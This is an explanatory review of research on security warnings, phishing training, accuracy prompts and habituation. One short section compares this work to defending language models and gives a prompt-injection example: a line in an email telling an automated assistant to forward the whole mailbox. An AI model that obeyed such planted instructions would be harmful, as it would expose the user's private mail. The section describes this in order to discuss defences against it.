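# Warnings and prompts at the moment of exposure versus lasting training against manipulation

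## Warning people at the moment or training them in advance

Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to trick the recipient into giving away private information, such as a password, or opening a harmful file. Software stops many of these messages, and organisations rely on two kinds of help for people who receive the rest. A just-in-time defence is a warning, prompt or pause that appears when a person meets a possible manipulation. Durable training is teaching or practice in advance, meant to change how the person responds later, without any aid. Both options also exist for stopping people from passing on false news on social media, and developers of AI language models face a similar choice.

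### One email and the defences around it

Suppose an office worker receives an email about a change to her employer's holiday policy. It appears to come from the personnel department, but a criminal wrote it, and its link leads to a copy of the company's login page that records whatever visitors type.

A filter on a company's mail system can remove a malicious message before an employee sees it. UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system with some 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month, and its filter blocks half of them, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). The article calculates that if a filter had a 99.9% success rate, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious messages a month could still get through. This figure comes from an assumed error rate (0.1% of 15 million) in a vendor's trade magazine rather than a count of real attacks, but it shows how many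 messages a very good filter can leave for people to judge.

A stricter filter would catch more phishing, but it would also throw away genuine invoices and contracts. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports that companies often make their filters permissive and have the mail program put a warning on top of messages that look suspicious but that the software cannot confidently label as phishing. So the worker may see a banner above the holiday email. If she clicks the link anyway, her browser may recognise the address as a known phishing site and warn her again. She may also have taken a course some months earlier on how to spot such messages, which is the only one of these defences that relies on her memory.

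Unlike a filter or block, even a forceful warning leaves the choice to the user. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) explain in *You've Been Warned* that phishing works by confusing people, which makes it hard for software to detect with complete accuracy, so the makers of browser warnings let users overrule them. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor reports that warnings experts see a warning as a last resort, for hazards that designers cannot remove. For example, early antivirus software asked the user what to do about every virus, while later versions quarantine most infected files by default. But she also grants that a person may be a better judge than a computer of whether an attachment is suspicious in its context. An office worker, for instance, knows whether she was expecting the attachment.

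Like the filter, some other technical measures don't require people to judge the email. HR Dive reports that researchers who had tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health recommended two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and password managers that work only on the correct domain. Such a manager would not fill in the password on the copied login page. A study in which people heed warnings is therefore little evidence that a warning is the best measure to install, since a block may still work better.

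Warnings differ in how hard they are to ignore. Egelman (2007) told a web-standards group that active indicators "interrupt the user's primary task, forcing a decision to be made", whereas passive ones are displayed without requiring a response. Internet Explorer 7 used both kinds. For a confirmed phishing site, it filled the screen with a warning that let users continue but recommended closing the window. For a site that was only suspicious, it showed a small pop-up box with no choice or recommendation. Cranor places warnings on a scale, with a coloured icon near the passive end and a message that stops all work until the user responds at the active end. She does not advise designers to make every warning as active as possible, because frequent interruptions about minor risks may teach people to ignore serious ones too. This effect is called habituation, the weakening of a response to a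 stimulus as it is repeated.

### Prompts and lessons

Some just-in-time defences don't judge the item a person is looking at. An accuracy prompt, for example, is a short message or question that makes people think about whether content is true. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, most often tested a version in which participants rate the accuracy of one neutral headline before they decide which other headlines they would share. A platform can use this prompt without first determining which headlines are false, which removes a large practical and political difficulty. But because the prompt doesn't identify false headlines, it can only help people who could tell true from false if they tried.

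A friction prompt is an extra step or question before a user shares or posts something. It need not mention whether the content is true. The Communication Initiative's summary of a toolbox of measures against misinformation gives the example of requiring users to read an article before they share it.

Lasting training comes in several formats. Many employers assign an annual course of videos and quizzes. Embedded training shows employees a lesson as soon as they click on a simulated phishing email, a harmless imitation sent by their employer. Inoculation, named after vaccination, exposes people to a weakened example of a manipulation technique and explains it to help them resist the technique later.

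Embedded training counts as lasting training, even though its lesson appears seconds after an employee clicks on a phishing email. The lesson comes too late to prevent that click and is meant to help the employee with later emails, which will arrive without a lesson. Part of the effect might come simply from reminding employees that phishing exists or that their employer is watching. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a large study of employees, was designed to separate the effects of the lesson, its timing and these reminders.

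### Nudges and boosts

Psychologists and policy researchers draw a similar distinction between "nudges" and "boosts". The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in 2008 for a change in the setting of a choice that predictably alters what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. The standard example is automatic enrolment in a pension plan. Employees may leave, but leaving takes effort, so most stay. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrasted this with the "boost", an intervention that builds a competence people can choose whether to use for their own ends. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) give the example of teaching people to deal with online misinformation as professional fact-checkers do, by leaving the page and searching for what others say about its source.

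Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff compare nudges and boosts along seven dimensions, including the target (behaviour or competence), the assumptions about how the mind works, and the ethics. A nudge may work without the person noticing it, but a boost cannot, because it needs the person's cooperation. Reversibility is the dimension that matters most for experiments. If behaviour returns to where it was when a working intervention is removed and everything else stays the same, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the change persists, it was more likely a boost.

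Suppose the office worker's employer switches off the banners on suspicious emails. If she then clicks as often as she did before the banners were introduced, they steered her without teaching her anything. If she has picked up the habit of comparing the sender's name with the address behind it, the banners had a boosting side effect, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say is possible when a nudge acts repeatedly on the same behaviour. Some banners might encourage this habit. Lain and colleagues showed some participants a version that listed the reasons for suspicion, including a mismatch between the sender's name and address. Only a test without the banner can show whether people learn from such a list.

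The distinction between warning people at the moment and training them in advance does not exactly match the one between nudges and boosts. Sunstein calls warnings and reminders "educative nudges", and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that these largely overlap with what they call short-term boosts, which improve a decision in one place and at one time. A classic nudge such as a pension default works through inertia, whereas a warning works only if the reader has some motivation and skill, and bad wording can make it fail. Lasting training, if it succeeds, is a long-term boost. Accuracy prompts are harder to classify. *Self-certification*, a study of sharing on social media, describes them as nudges, which fits a prompt that only asks a question about a headline. But Pennycook and Rand also count a short set of digital-literacy tips as an accuracy prompt, and such tips teach readers a little.

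Herzog and Hertwig offer a checklist for choosing between boosting and nudging. Boosting requires people who are able and motivated to learn. Nudging becomes questionable if people's goals differ or are unclear, if its designers may not be benevolent, or if the aim is lasting behaviour that carries over to new situations. For phishing, differing goals are a weak objection to nudging, since hardly anyone wants to give a password to a thief. The need for lasting behaviour is a stronger objection, because the next attack may come by telephone, where there is no warning banner.

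Herzog and Hertwig's favourite hybrid is the "self-nudge", which they class as a boost because the skill lies in knowing how to rearrange one's own surroundings. For example, the phone app one sec adds friction by making users wait a few seconds before a distracting app opens, but users install it themselves and choose which apps it delays.

### What each approach depends on

The argument for warnings rests mostly on timing. Cranor divides the path from a security message to an action into stages. The person must notice the message, understand it and know what to do, and then remember it when the occasion arises and recognise that it applies. A warning that appears automatically when software detects a hazard largely spares the person that final stage. For example, someone whose browser flags a suspicious login page doesn't have to remember a course on login pages.

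A warning at the moment of exposure depends on something detecting the hazard. When Egelman and colleagues built fake Amazon and eBay pages for their experiment, the browsers would not have flagged them, so the researchers edited Firefox's local list of phishing sites and got Microsoft to add the pages' addresses to its own list. A criminal's hour-old page may also go undetected. Warnings, especially passive ones, also depend on people paying attention. And someone who has grown used to warnings may take the absence of one as a sign of safety, a problem that applies to the filter as well.

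Training doesn't rely on software to detect a threat, so in principle it covers the new site, the text message and the caller who claims to be from the bank. But unlike a warning, it requires people to remember what they learned and apply it to new situations, which Cranor calls knowledge retention and knowledge transfer. An employee may recognize a trick in emails like the course examples yet miss it in a text message or phone call. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and in one case after one month. The usual remedy is a booster, a later and shorter repeat of the training, and a fair comparison with a banner should include its cost.

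Both approaches put the burden on the individual. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Empowering Individuals* raises this concern about the misinformation toolbox as a whole, which leaves out the algorithms and economic incentives that reward sensational content.

### How researchers measure the effect

The usual measure for browser warnings is the click-through rate, the share of displayed warnings that users bypass. Adherence is the share they heed, so a click-through rate of 10% means adherence of 90%. The click-through rate leaves out every attack for which no warning appeared. Suppose the browser recognises 60 of 100 visits to phishing sites and users bypass 10% of the 60 warnings. Those 6 visits go ahead, as do the 40 that triggered no warning. The click-through rate is only 10%, but 46 of the 100 visits end on a phishing page.

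Phishing simulations use a different figure with a similar name, the click rate or failure rate, which is the share of recipients who click the link in the email. It depends heavily on the email. Ho and colleagues found that dull lures drew clicks from 1–2% of users, while others drew more than 30%. An employer who sends a tempting message in January and a dull one in June will therefore see a large improvement whether or not any training took place. A control group, a randomly chosen set of people who get the same emails but no training, guards against this mistake. In the hospital experiment, control-group employees who clicked saw only an error page.

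For misinformation, the main measure is sharing discernment, the rate of sharing true items minus the rate of sharing false ones. Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 experiments in which participants said how likely they were to share headlines, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | True headlines | False headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.396 | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| After an accuracy prompt | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.095 |

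The prompt raised discernment by 0.040, nearly all of it because people became less willing to share false headlines. If an alarming message instead lowered both sharing figures in the top row by 0.05, people would share fewer false headlines, but discernment would stay at 0.055 because sharing of true headlines would fall by the same amount. That is why Pennycook and Rand prefer the difference between the two figures to a simple count of false items. The figures are intentions stated in a survey, which may differ from what the same people do on their phones.

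The table shows that discernment rose by about 73% (Pennycook and Rand's own pooled estimate is 71.7%), or by four hundredths of the scale. Both figures are correct, though the first sounds much larger. It is a relative change, which compares the change with the starting level, while the second is an absolute change, the difference between the two levels. If 10% of untrained employees click on a phishing email and 8% of trained ones do, training has cut clicks by 2 percentage points in absolute terms and by 20% in relative terms. In a company of 10,000 people, that means 800 clicks instead of 1,000, though an attacker may need only one.

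Relative figures exaggerate a change most when the starting level is low. Herzog and Hertwig, in a German-language article, use the example of a risk that rises from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, an increase of 100%. They advise asking for the two absolute figures whenever someone quotes a relative one, and they present this habit as a boost. The habit is useful for reading phishing research. Ho and colleagues, for instance, report that employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but add that the effect is small in absolute terms.

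### The same choice in language models

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and automated assistants, face a similar choice. An attacker can plant a manipulation in the prompt, the text that a model receives for a particular task, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any web page or email that comes with it. For example, a line in an email might tell an automated assistant to forward the whole mailbox. An inference-time safeguard protects the model while it is running. It might be a reminder in the prompt to treat emails as information and never as orders, or a separate filter that checks what goes in and out. Training-time hardening instead changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model usually practices on examples of such attacks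 so that it resists them without outside help. Researchers score both approaches by the attack success rate, the share of attempts to make the model misbehave that succeed. A reminder in the prompt is a warning, like the banner on the office worker's email, because the outcome still depends on how the model responds, while a separate filter that stops the output blocks the attack, like the mail server's filter.

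## Browser warnings about phishing sites and invalid certificates

If the office worker clicks the link in the holiday email, her browser checks the address before it displays the copied login page. When an attack is certain, the browser shows an error page that the user cannot bypass, as Akhawe and Felt (2013) explain in *Alice in Warningland*. Otherwise it shows a warning that the user can overrule. Researchers have mostly studied warnings about phishing sites and invalid certificates, which look alike on the screen but are based on different evidence.

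### How a browser decides to warn

Browsers recognise phishing sites mainly by using lists. In 2013 Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox used Google's Safe Browsing list, which covers phishing sites and sites that spread malware (harmful software). The browser regularly downloaded a copy and compared it with the addresses a user visited. If it found a match, it showed a warning only after checking with Google's server that the address was still on the list. Akhawe and Felt treat the rate of false alarms as negligible, so someone who bypasses such a warning is almost always making a mistake. But the list can't include a site that nobody has found yet.

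Software can also look for suspicious features in a page's address and content. This can catch a site that is on no list, but the result is only a probability. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (Petelka, Zou and Schaub, 2019) cites a detector called CANTINA+, which at best wrongly flagged 1.35% of legitimate items. At that rate, someone who opens 100 honest pages a day would see a false alarm on most days.

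A browser shows a certificate warning when it cannot verify a website's identity. When it opens a secure connection (an address beginning with "https"), the browser encrypts the traffic and requests a certificate from the website's server. The certificate is a digital document that links the server to the site's name. The browser checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the name matches and that the certificate has not expired. Researchers usually call these warnings SSL warnings, after the old name of the security protocol now called TLS.

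A failed certificate check may mean someone on the network is impersonating the site to read or alter the traffic. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues give the example of Syrian internet users, who saw these warnings when their telecommunications ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users. But a badly configured server or the login screen of a café's Wi-Fi can cause the same failure, and the browser usually can't tell these from an attack.

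A valid certificate shows that the browser has reached the site named in the address bar, but a criminal may own that site. Petelka and his co-authors set up secure connections for the three imitation phishing domains in their experiment. A certificate check would probably not flag the office worker's copied login page, though it might well flag a genuine but neglected page on her company's network.

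### Warnings in the laboratory

Egelman and colleagues tested phishing warnings on 60 people in Pittsburgh who believed they were in a study of online shopping. Participants used their own email accounts and credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item on eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a phishing email about the order and asked the participant to check that the order was ready to ship. The emails threatened to cancel the order unless the participant followed a link, and 58 of the 60 participants clicked at least one.

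| Warning shown | Participants | Clicked a phishing link | Entered information on the fake site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The paper reports that 79% of participants heeded the active warnings, although the counts in its table give 30 of 39, or 77%. Only one of the ten people who got the passive warning heeded it. The other nine gave information to the fake site, the same number as in the group without a warning. The passive warning could take up to five seconds to appear, and anyone who was already typing dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten missed it on at least one site, and two of these six never saw it.

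Internet Explorer's active warning also interrupted people but was much less effective than Firefox's. Half of those who saw it said they recognised it, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar screen for certificate errors, so many people took the phishing warning for a familiar false alarm. "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant said. A browser's false alarms can thus lead people to ignore its accurate warnings.

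The active warnings protected some people who understood very little. Two participants closed the window as soon as the warning appeared, then went back to the email and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times and concluded that the website was broken. Of those who heeded a warning, 32% still believed that the email came from Amazon or eBay, so they thought their order would be cancelled. The researchers asked 25 participants where the fraudulent links had come from, and only three realised that an outsider had sent the emails. So a warning can keep someone off a phishing site and leave them just as ready to believe the next phishing email, which may lead to a site that the browser doesn't detect.

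The researchers assigned people to groups by the browser they already used rather than at random, so differences between Firefox and Internet Explorer users could explain part of the gap between the two active warnings. With ten people in each group, the comparison between the passive warning and no warning could have missed a modest benefit. The emails, which arrived just after a real purchase, were more convincing than most phishing.

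Certificate warnings did worse in the laboratory. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine and colleagues (2009) had 100 people look up information on websites and showed them certificate warnings along the way. Akhawe and Felt report that on the website of the participants' own bank, 90% bypassed the warning in Firefox 2, 55% in Firefox 3 and 90% in Internet Explorer 7. On a university library's website, the figures were 95%, 60% and 100%, so people were only slightly more careful on the bank's site. Some thought a real attack was less likely on a bank's website, but a certificate warning there is more likely to be genuine, because banks rarely misconfigure their servers.

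Firefox 3's warning was harder to get past than the other browsers' warnings, and some participants asked to switch browsers because they found it too complicated. Sunshine and colleagues also found that 20% of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered a false warning because of configuration errors, so clicking through was often a reasonable choice.

Sotirakopoulos and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a more representative group, and 80% of Firefox 3.5 users bypassed the warning on their bank's website. But more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Schechter and colleagues had found a similar problem in an earlier experiment. Of their 57 participants, 53% bypassed a warning at a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. The others were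 protecting invented passwords, so they had less reason to be careful.

### Real warnings in 2013

By then many security experts thought warnings were nearly useless. Akhawe and Felt quote Felten and McGraw's well-known quip that users would always prefer dancing pigs to security. To test this view outside the laboratory, Akhawe and Felt used telemetry, the usage statistics that browsers send to their makers if the user agrees. They recorded 25,405,944 warnings in Chrome and Firefox between late April and early July 2013 and counted how often users continued to the site.

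| Warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most users turned back, even though they were using their own accounts and computers. This contradicted the belief that people ignore warnings whatever their design. Since most of the laboratory studies, browsers had also replaced small dialogs and toolbar symbols with full-page warnings.

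The results are worse when weighted by the number of warnings of each kind. Chrome's certificate warnings made up about two-thirds of the total, while phishing warnings, which users usually heeded, made up only 2%. Applying the rates in the table to these shares suggests that users bypassed about half of all the warnings they saw.

These rates don't directly measure harm. A person who bypasses a phishing warning may still notice the fraud before typing a password. Telemetry can't show which certificate warnings were false alarms, so some of the 70.2% may have been right to continue. The data also come only from people who agreed to share statistics, about 1% of Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt suspect that these people are, if anything, more willing than others to click through dialogs, which would make the true rates lower.

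Differences in how the browsers worked explain part of the gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates for certificate warnings. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, and Chrome didn't. In Akhawe and Felt's example, a user leaves one site after a warning and visits another nine times despite its warning. In Firefox she would see two warnings and bypass one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome the same behavior would produce ten warnings and nine bypasses, a rate of 90%. Chrome also blocked users completely from sites such as Google, PayPal and Twitter when their certificates failed, so its click-through rate left out cases in which people might have been most cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that these blocks could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points in the gap.

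Some users clearly took the details into account. Chrome users bypassed 81.8% of warnings about untrusted issuers but 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates. In 21.3% of cases where Firefox users reached the last dialog before an untrusted site, they unticked the box that would store their decision permanently. They went ahead, but apparently didn't want to trust the site for good. Chrome users bypassed the most common certificate error fastest, which fits the idea that attention to warnings fades with repetition.

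Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users, who tend to be technically experienced, bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against a fake login page. In Egelman's experiment, Internet Explorer users with more technical experience also tended to ignore the warnings more often. By contrast, Petelka and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on a security quiz were less likely to click on phishing links. Technical skill is evidently different from knowledge of how people are deceived, and it may even make users overconfident.

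### Redesigning Chrome's certificate warning

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues at Google then tested how much of Chrome's high click-through rate came from the design of its warning. In August 2013 they randomly assigned Chrome installations to the existing warning or one of six alternatives, including a near-copy of Firefox's, and recorded 130,754 warnings. Because everyone was using Chrome, differences between Chrome and Firefox users could not affect the comparison.

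The copy of Firefox's warning reduced the click-through rate from 67.9% to 56.1%. The real warning had one more dialog, at which about 15% of users turned back, and including it might have lowered the rate by another 8 percentage points. The researchers therefore attributed between a third and a half of the difference between the browsers to design.

Most of the features the researchers tested made little difference. Some psychological experiments had found that people cooperate more near a picture of watching eyes, so the researchers added a drawing of a policeman to one version of Chrome's warning and a criminal to another. With the policeman, 68.9% of users clicked through, slightly more than with no picture, and with the criminal, 66.5% did. Removing the human figure from the copied Firefox warning had no effect, and neither did restyling it to look like a Google product. Requiring an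 extra click didn't deter people either, since 98% of those who took the first step past the warning also took the next. By elimination, the researchers suspected that Firefox's wording, layout or choice of default button made the difference.

The 2015 study tested a completely new warning. The team wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to make the safe choice. They replaced a long paragraph about certificates and operating systems with the title "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. A readability formula rated the new text at a sixth-grade level and the old text at an eleventh-grade level.

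The team used short online surveys, which drew 7,537 responses, to test whether people understood the warnings. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. Among people who saw the new text, 49.2% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware", compared with 37.7% of those who saw Chrome's old text. The new text did better, but guessing between the two answers would have given 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements with either text, and most people picked "All of the above".

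The new warning also used what the team called opinionated design, which makes the recommended choice the most visible one. The button for returning to safety was bright blue, while the link for continuing was plain grey text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". For a month in 2014, the team showed four versions of the warning to users of pre-release Chrome to separate the effects of wording and layout.

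| Text | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | Opinionated, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | Opinionated, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone added about one point, while the full redesign added 27. Google released the grey version in Chrome 37. Adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62% after the release, and was still 61% several months later. This before-and-after comparison isn't an experiment, but its result is consistent with the randomised test. The stable rate suggests that the rise wasn't due simply to novelty, although most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so few had much chance to get used to the new design.

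The redesign was a nudge, in Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's terms. People made the safe choice more often because the page steered them towards it, though their understanding had barely improved. The results give no evidence that they would recognise the same danger without the warning.

The redesign also has a drawback that telemetry can't measure. Someone who doesn't realise that the "Advanced" link leads to the site may give up on a legitimate page or open it in another browser. Felt and colleagues had found no such complaints in Chrome's help centre when they published. They also couldn't tell whether adherence had risen during real attacks or only during false alarms.

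### Moving the warning to the link

A browser warning appears after the user has decided to visit the site. Petelka and colleagues argue that people find it hard to reverse a decision, and that email programs should therefore put the warning beside the suspicious link. In an online experiment, the researchers gave 701 people an inbox of ten emails and told them to check whether the links worked. Three of the emails, imitating Chase, Venmo and Yahoo, contained a phishing link. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of seven conditions.

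| Warning | Click-through rate for phishing links |
|---|---|
| None | 76.67% |
| Banner at the top of the email | 44.00% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 33.65% |
| Beside the link, appears when the pointer is over it | 30.36% |
| Beside the link, always visible, original link disabled | 15.64% |
| Full-page browser warning after the click | 11.78% |
| Beside the link, appears when the pointer is over it, original link disabled | 8.67% |

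The warnings beside the link displayed the site's real address. In some versions the link itself was disabled, so anyone who still wanted to visit the site had to click the address inside the warning. Forced attention, as the researchers call this design, made a large difference, but it hardly mattered whether the warning was always visible or appeared only when the pointer was over the link. People who saw a banner spent more time hovering over links, apparently searching for the dangerous one, and then often clicked it anyway.

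The best link warning and the browser warning did not differ significantly, and the task probably made both look more effective than they would be in everyday use. Participants who saw a full-page warning after clicking had already learned what they needed to know about the link, so they had no reason to continue. A disabled link may have had the same effect. An office worker who expects to find the new holiday policy behind the link has a stronger motive to continue. The participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, also knew more about security than the general public. They answered 69% of the questions on a security quiz correctly, compared with 43% in a national survey.

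In the experiment by Petelka and colleagues, every phishing link had a warning and every warning was correct. As participants saw more warnings beside links, they spent less time examining the phishing links. The researchers interpret this as a sign that participants had begun to rely on the warnings. Relying on them saves effort, but it is safe only as long as the detector works.

### Warnings since 2015

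The click-through rates from 2013 to 2015 describe warning designs that browsers have since replaced or revised, and the latest Chrome figure above is from January 2015. The rates are good evidence that design can change behaviour by tens of percentage points, but they don't show how many people bypass a warning today.

Much of the later work has focused on detection. Google announced in March 2024 that Chrome would check addresses against the list on its servers in real time. Standard protection had previously used a copy on the user's device, which Chrome refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. Google had found that the average malicious site existed for less than ten minutes, so many could appear and vanish between updates.

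In May 2025 Google added to Chrome a small language model that runs on the user's computer, at first for people who had chosen the Enhanced Protection setting. If a page behaves like a fake technical-support alert, for instance by trying to lock the keyboard, the model assesses the page's purpose. Chrome sends the result to Safe Browsing, which decides whether to warn the user. Unlike a list of reported sites, this method can respond to a page that nobody has reported, but it must also avoid flagging genuine support pages.

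Google also announced in October 2025 that Chrome 154, planned for October 2026, would by default ask for permission before a person's first visit to any public website without a secure connection. To limit warnings, Chrome does not repeat them for insecure sites that a person visits regularly, and the default setting excludes private addresses such as the settings page of a home router. A phishing site with a valid certificate would not trigger this warning.

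## Why people stop noticing repeated warnings

Chrome plans not to repeat its warning on insecure sites that a person visits regularly, on the assumption that repetition weakens a warning. But people also ignore warnings for other reasons. Suppose an office worker sees a banner on suspicious emails ten times in a month and clicks past the tenth. She may no longer notice it, because it looks like the other nine. She may notice it but not believe it, because the nine earlier emails were genuine. Or she may read it and decide that this email is safe, because a colleague told her to expect it.

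The right remedy depends on the explanation. A new design might help if she has grown used to the banner, but if she has learned that it is usually wrong, her employer needs a more accurate detector. If she has good reasons to trust the email, there may be nothing to fix.

### Telling the explanations apart

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven earlier studies of habituation to security warnings, seven of which inferred habituation without measuring it. In one of the seven, Krol and colleagues found that 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. That answer is equally consistent with habituation and with a history of false alarms.

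If people ignore a warning because of habituation, their response should fade even if every warning is correct, recover at least partly after a break from the warnings, and strengthen again when the warning looks different. They may also miss a change in the text. People who distrust a warning because of false alarms may still read it, and a new colour shouldn't restore their trust for long. People who make a considered choice to ignore a warning can usually explain what it meant and why they went ahead, and they should be more careful when more is at stake.

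Vance and colleagues measured people's attention to warnings directly, then tested whether their behaviour changed in the same way. The cleanest experiment, which they did not run, would show everyone the same number of warnings and vary the share that were false.

### Brain scans and eye movements

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. When people see the same picture repeatedly, the response in some areas falls, and researchers use this drop to measure habituation. In 2015, researchers reported that activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell sharply after only the second showing of a warning.

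Anderson, Vance and colleagues also designed polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time they appear on screen. For *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), they scanned the brains of 25 people and found that the response in regions related to attention fell less for these warnings than for ordinary ones. The four best variations added a symbol, turned the background red, made the warning jiggle or made it grow as it appeared. In a second experiment, 80 people saw these variations on their own computers. The researchers used mouse movements as a stand-in for attention and again found less habituation.

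Both experiments left open whether the advantage would last beyond a single session. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days and tracked their eye movements during the scans. Each day, participants saw 20 unchanging warnings four times each and another 20 warnings in four variations each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. The researchers included new software pictures every day to separate habituation from tiredness, which should have affected responses to the new pictures too.

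The average number of fixations on the warnings, or places where the eyes paused, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. In the statistical model, fixations fell within a day by about 0.25 per repeat, or about 0.76 between the first and fourth showings. Participants regained about 0.37 overnight, roughly half of that loss, so the decline continued over the week. The scans showed a similar partial recovery, though it was no longer significant by the fifth day.

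Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in attention but did not stop it. The eye-tracking estimates imply that attention to the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly across the week. The researchers had predicted that attention would also recover more overnight with the changing warnings, but it did not.

This experiment measured attention under unusual conditions, with participants lying in a scanner, viewing 260 images a day and making no decisions about their own computers. People may also glance only briefly at a familiar warning and still obey it because they have already decided what to do when it appears, so a fall in attention shows habituation but doesn't show that anyone is less safe.

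### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps on their own Android phones on each of 15 weekdays. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

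Of the 134 people who started, 102 took part on enough days to be included. They saw an average of 4.74 permission warnings a day, a far more realistic number than in the scanner. Of the 7,248 warnings in total, 2,695 listed a forbidden permission. The researchers randomly assigned 55 participants to a warning that always looked the same and 47 to one that changed each time.

| Warning | Rejected risky apps at the start | Rejected risky apps after three weeks |
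|---|---|---|
| Same appearance | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

The participants knew the rule, and the warning correctly listed the permissions the app requested, so neither confusion nor an inaccurate detector can easily explain the drop. After a break of a day or more, they were again more likely to reject a risky app, as habituation would predict.

Nothing bad happened to participants who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the danger wasn't real, which is another form of the false-alarm explanation. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet people who saw the changing warning stayed much more cautious. That is a good argument that habituation caused much of the 21-point gap between the groups. It doesn't explain the 11-point drop among people who saw the changing warning, which could come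 from habituation, lost fear of the apps or impatience to finish the task.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to warnings. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, whereas most people rarely install an app that requests permission to sell their data. Three weeks is also a short test of a design whose advantage depends on novelty. The researchers introduced a new set of variations every four days, so an employer copying the method would need a steady supply of new designs.

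Habituation can also spread between messages that look alike. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and one fMRI experiment in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. This can happen even if people consciously know the difference. Vance and colleagues cite a count of nearly 26 notifications a day for the average Android user, so people can already be habituated to a rare security warning the first time they see it. Making the warning look different from notifications, or making people respond to it differently, reduced the effect.

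### Making people read the important line

Another approach keeps the warning the same but makes it hard to dismiss without reading the important line. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid people on Mechanical Turk to review three online games. The third game seemed to need new software, and participants saw an imitation Windows dialog for approving the installation. Half the versions of the dialog named the publisher as Microsoft and half as "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros in place of the letter o. The dialog was reached by 2,277 people.

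The researchers compared a plain dialog with designs that highlighted the publisher's name or delayed the install button. In the most demanding design, people had to retype the name before they could install.

| Dialog | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and could not identify it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Moving highlight and five-second delay | 60% | 31% | 15% |
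| Retype the publisher's name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the plain dialog, people were almost as willing to install from the fake publisher as from the real one, and most of those who accepted the fake one had not noticed its name. The delay and the retyping halved installations from the fake publisher but hardly affected those from the real one, so they made people more discerning rather than just more reluctant.

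The last two columns also help separate inattention from choice. Of the 96 people who were shown the fake name in the retyping version, 31 retyped it and installed the software, but only 8 of those 31 failed to pick out the name later. The other 23 had noticed it and went ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software would protect them, a mistaken belief that forcing them to read the name can't correct.

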